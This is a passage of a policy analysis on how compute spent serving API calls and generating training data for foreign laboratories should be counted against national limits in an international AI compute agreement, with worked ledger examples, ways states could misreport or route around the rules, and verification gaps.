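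Supporters can answer that inspectors should learn what API calls were for from the laboratory's own training files, and never ask the provider to read everyone's prompts. Providers could then send an inspectorate ownership details for large customers and publish only totals for each state. This would protect ordinary users fairly well, but it would give up the evidence that exposed the 2026 campaigns. Providers would still look for fraud for their own purposes, so the privacy complaint would remain, though the national account would add little to it.

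The cost would depend mostly on the number of customers checked. If confirming a customer's parent company took one working day, checking the 1,900 Anthropic customers that spend at least $1 million would take one person between eight and nine years, or a team of nine about a year. Anthropic could afford that with its $11.6 billion in quarterly sales.

Official estimates of the work involved in a licence application can be too low. The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year under the January rule and allowed 29.7 minutes for each form. ArentFox Schiff warns that exporters will find it burdensome to collect the information they need even to apply. The Bureau's estimate appears to cover the paperwork but not most of the research, such as getting the list of remote users from the foreign company that will receive the chips.

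Small providers would find checks hardest to afford. A company with ten employees can rent a few servers, run an open-weight model and sell API access to it. Exempting such companies would leave little compute uncounted at first, but a laboratory could spread its purchases across many of them. Small providers could instead send token totals and customer names to an inspectorate, which would investigate the customers' ownership for them.

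## How each rule would work under a limit on national compute

Untraced calls matter most when a state is close to its limit. Suppose there are two states, A and B, with compute measured in units of 10^24 FLOP a year. A's data centres perform 100 units, 10 of which serve API calls from customers whose parent companies are in B. Laboratories in B train models on the outputs of 3 of those 10 units. B's data centres perform 40 units, including 2 that serve API calls from A's customers, who don't train on the outputs.

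### One ledger, several totals

| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial account | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Consumption account | 100 − 10 + 2 = 92 | 40 − 2 + 10 = 48 | 140 |
| Training data only | 100 − 3 = 97 | 40 + 3 = 43 | 140 |
| Training data only, but A doesn't subtract | 100 | 43 | 143 |

The chips in the two states performed 140 units, so the 143 in the last row counts 3 units twice. B's figure in that row is right and A's is too high. If A's limit were 98, the double counting alone would put A over it.

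Suppose B's limit is 45 and A's is 95, so that together they equal the total compute the chips performed. B complies under the territorial and training-data accounts but exceeds its limit by 3 units under the consumption account. A complies under the consumption account but exceeds its limit under the other two. The choice of rule therefore decides which state is in breach, and negotiators who knew these figures in advance would probably argue for the rule that suited them.

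A rule that restricts transfers does not count one country's compute toward another's total. If A stops its providers from selling answers for training to B, A's chips perform 97 units and B's still perform 40. B's laboratories might then generate the answers at home with whatever model they have, which would raise B's total to 43, the same as under the training-data account.

All of this assumes that A's providers know their customers. Suppose they can trace only half of the calls from B. A subtracts 5 units instead of 10, B adds 5, and the consumption account gives A 97 and B 43. B appears to be within its limit, although its companies used 48 units. B's breach would show up only if the providers traced more than 7 of the 10 units. A needs them to trace at least 7 to meet its own limit of 95, so A has a strong reason to identify customers in B, and B has an equally strong reason not to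 help.

### Reasons to misreport

A could also overstate its service to B. If it labels 5 units of its own research as service to B, it subtracts 15 units and reports 87. B declares only the 10 units it used and reports 48. The sum falls to 135, and anyone with the inspectors' figure of 140 can see that 5 units are missing, but not which state is lying.

A matching rule like the Paris Agreement's would stop this, because A could subtract only what B had agreed to add. UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* (2021), a draft from the UN climate conference in Glasgow, shows how much checking such a rule requires. It asks technical advisers to write guidelines under which reviewers check that all the participating countries' reports agree, recommend action when they don't, and set out any consequences for a country that fails to respond. The draft also provides for registries,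 a shared database and a central accounting platform.

Trade in emission cuts is easier to match because governments authorise it, so each government knows what it has to record. But a laboratory in B can buy answers for a year before its government finds out, and by then the government has little reason to record them.

Matching also fails if the two governments cooperate. Suppose a friendly third state, C, is well below its limit and agrees to accept A's 5 invented units. The two records match and the world total is correct, but A has still cheated if the limits are meant to keep it level with a rival.

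A's provider could get a similar result by overstating the size of its model. If it declares 400 billion active parameters when the model has 100 billion, the compute behind the same tokens looks four times as large. The laboratory in B knows only the number of tokens, so an inspector would need to see the model to check its size.

B's best opportunity is to buy answers instead of running models. Suppose 15 of the units on its own chips go to ordinary work such as translation and coding help. Its firms move all of that work to models hosted in A, and its laboratories use the freed chips for 15 units of training. B still hosts 40 units, so its total stays at 40 under the territorial account and at 43 under the training-data account. Only its consumption total changes, rising from 48 to 63. Counting only training data therefore has a serious weakness, because a state can send its office work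 abroad to make room for the training that the limit was supposed to restrain. A would have to host 115 units, so its own limit might prevent the deal, but a host with spare allowance could accept it.

Companies move between hosts when one becomes harder to use. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe. That example involves rented chips rather than an API, but switching to another API takes much less work than moving a training run.

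A relay through C would help B meet its limit under the consumption account. If a company in C buys 3 of B's 10 units and passes the answers to a laboratory in B, the account assigns 92 units to A, 45 to B and 3 to C (ignoring any compute that C hosts). This puts B exactly at its limit. The sum is still 140 because every subtraction has a matching addition. Checking the sum can reveal missing or repeated entries, but not an entry under the wrong state. C could correct the record by naming the laboratory, but it has little reason to do so unless it is near its own limit.

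If C hasn't signed the agreement, no country adds the 3 units to its total, so under the matching rule A can't subtract them and stays at 95. That at least pushes A's providers to check resellers more closely. Proxy services already relay calls for Chinese laboratories, so a treaty would have to deal with them from its first year.

### Who confirms each entry

| Entry | Who could confirm it | Main gap |
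|---|---|---|
| 100 units hosted in A, 40 in B | International inspectors at the data centres | Hidden or very small sites |
| 10 units served to B, 2 served to A | The provider for the amount, the customer's state for the parent company | False names and undisclosed model sizes |
| 3 units that became training data | The laboratory, then inspectors with access to its files and invoices | Laboratories that declare nothing |
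| 3 units relayed through C | The reseller and C's authorities | C loses nothing by staying silent |

Existing proposals are much better at confirming what compute a state hosts than whom that compute serves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on how much compute is in use. Only two would require compute providers to check their customers, and even those checks might cover only the model provider that rents the chips, not the laboratory that sends it API calls.

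The hosted totals are uncertain too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but located the data centres for only about 15% of the chips. However, it searched only for large sites and used public sources. Analysts can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, in satellite images, but may miss smaller ones.

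Small sites matter more for API calls than for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests exempting facilities from inspection if they can't support a large training run. But answering an API call takes only enough chips to hold one copy of the model, so a state could run a large inference service from many exempt sites. An error of 3% in A's hosted total would be as large as all the training data that B bought.

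Inspectors and providers would also have to measure compute in the same way. Suppose the inspectors multiply chip time by the rated speed, while the providers calculate operations from tokens, and all the chips run at a tenth of their rated speed. The 10 units that A served to B appear as 1, and the 2 units that B served to A appear as 0.2. The consumption account gives B 40.8 instead of 48, well within its limit. The two states' totals still add up to 140, so comparing their records would not expose the mistake.

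Where A and B are rivals, neither will want to rely on the other's figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would support independent verification by the United States and China for this reason. Verification is easier with chips than with customer records, since a Chinese inspector who examined a US provider's logs could also learn about its other customers. Both countries would probably find a neutral inspectorate more acceptable.

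### An open-weight model on the laboratory's own chips

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download it. Suppose that B's laboratories stop buying the 3 units of training answers from A and instead generate them in B with a downloaded model. A now hosts 97 units and B hosts 43, and the territorial and training-data accounts both give these figures. The consumption account still gives 92 and 48, because B's customers still buy the other 7 units from A.

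No foreign compute is used for serving here, and none of the accounts needs a special rule. Inspectors count the work at B's own data centres along with everything else. The territorial account still gives B an incentive to buy, because it counts 43 against B if B generates the answers itself and 40 if B gets them from A.

Thinking Machines, a US company, provides a real example. It released its model Inkling on 15 July 2026, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) and The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* both reported that the company had trained it on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company confirms this in its announcement, *Inkling*, which states that post-training began with synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". According to the announcement, this step used a small fraction of the compute,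 and most went to reinforcement learning.

The source doesn't state where Kimi K2.5 was running, and the accounting depends on that. Moonshot released the trained weights, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), so Thinking Machines could have run the model on its own chips, or used it through NVIDIA's API or Moonshot's own service. The chips behind either service could be in the United States or abroad. The compute doesn't count toward China's total just because the model is Chinese. If the chips were in the United States, the compute counts toward the US total under every rule.

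Thinking Machines probably used very little compute to generate tokens with Kimi K2.5, compared with what it used to pre-train Inkling. NVIDIA lists about 33 billion active parameters for Kimi K2.5, so the model needs about 6.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Thinking Machines hasn't published how many tokens it generated, but 20 billion, the size of one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets, would have taken about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 8,000 times as much.

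An inspector could make that estimate because the size of an open-weight model is public. The number of tokens is harder to get. Thinking Machines' *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a public summary required by the EU, says the company's synthetic data came from "internal models and third party models", without naming the models or giving amounts. That isn't enough for an entry in a ledger, so inspectors would need the company's own logs.

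Open weights also let a laboratory avoid an account that covers only API calls. A laboratory in B could rent chips in A, run the downloaded model there and bring home only the answers. It would generate the same training data on the same foreign chips without making any API calls. To include this case, the training-data account would have to cover answers generated abroad under any kind of contract.

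### One answer used to train many models

Suppose five laboratories in B share the answers that took 3 units to generate, and each trains a model on them. The serving compute is still 3 units, so B's total under the training-data account should be 43. If B added 3 units for each model, its total would be 55, well over its limit, and the two states' figures would add up to 152.

Once a model's answers are public, it is harder to say which state's limit the compute should count against. *Kimi K2.5 Reasoning 1M Cleaned* is a dataset of Kimi K2.5's outputs on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. One record, for a short programming task, lists 26 input tokens, 1,222 output tokens and the name of the teacher model, but not the location of the chips that ran it. The answer took about 8 × 10^13 FLOP to generate, so a million answers of that length would take about 8 × 10^19.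 A laboratory that downloads the file pays nothing and uses no serving compute, regardless of how many others have already trained on it.

If the compute were counted against the first laboratory to train on such a file, each laboratory would have a reason to claim that another had used it earlier. Counting it against whoever paid to generate the answers avoids this problem, but C could then use its spare allowance to generate 3 units of answers and publish them for B's laboratories to download. B's total would stay at 40, and B would have the same training data as before. A consumption account has the same problem, since B's laboratories bought nothing. Limits on C's total would restrain this only if C were close to them.

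Stored answers also raise a timing problem. B's laboratory might buy answers in December and train on them in March. If the charge applies only when training begins, the compute is used in one year and the adjustment is made in the next. The Glasgow draft requires countries to use an emission cut in the period when it occurred, and makes each period's additions and subtractions final by a set date. The earlier year's compute ledger could similarly be reopened until a closing date to move the 3 units from A to B. After that date the units would stay with A, so a laboratory could keep them off B's total permanently by delaying training until the date had passed.
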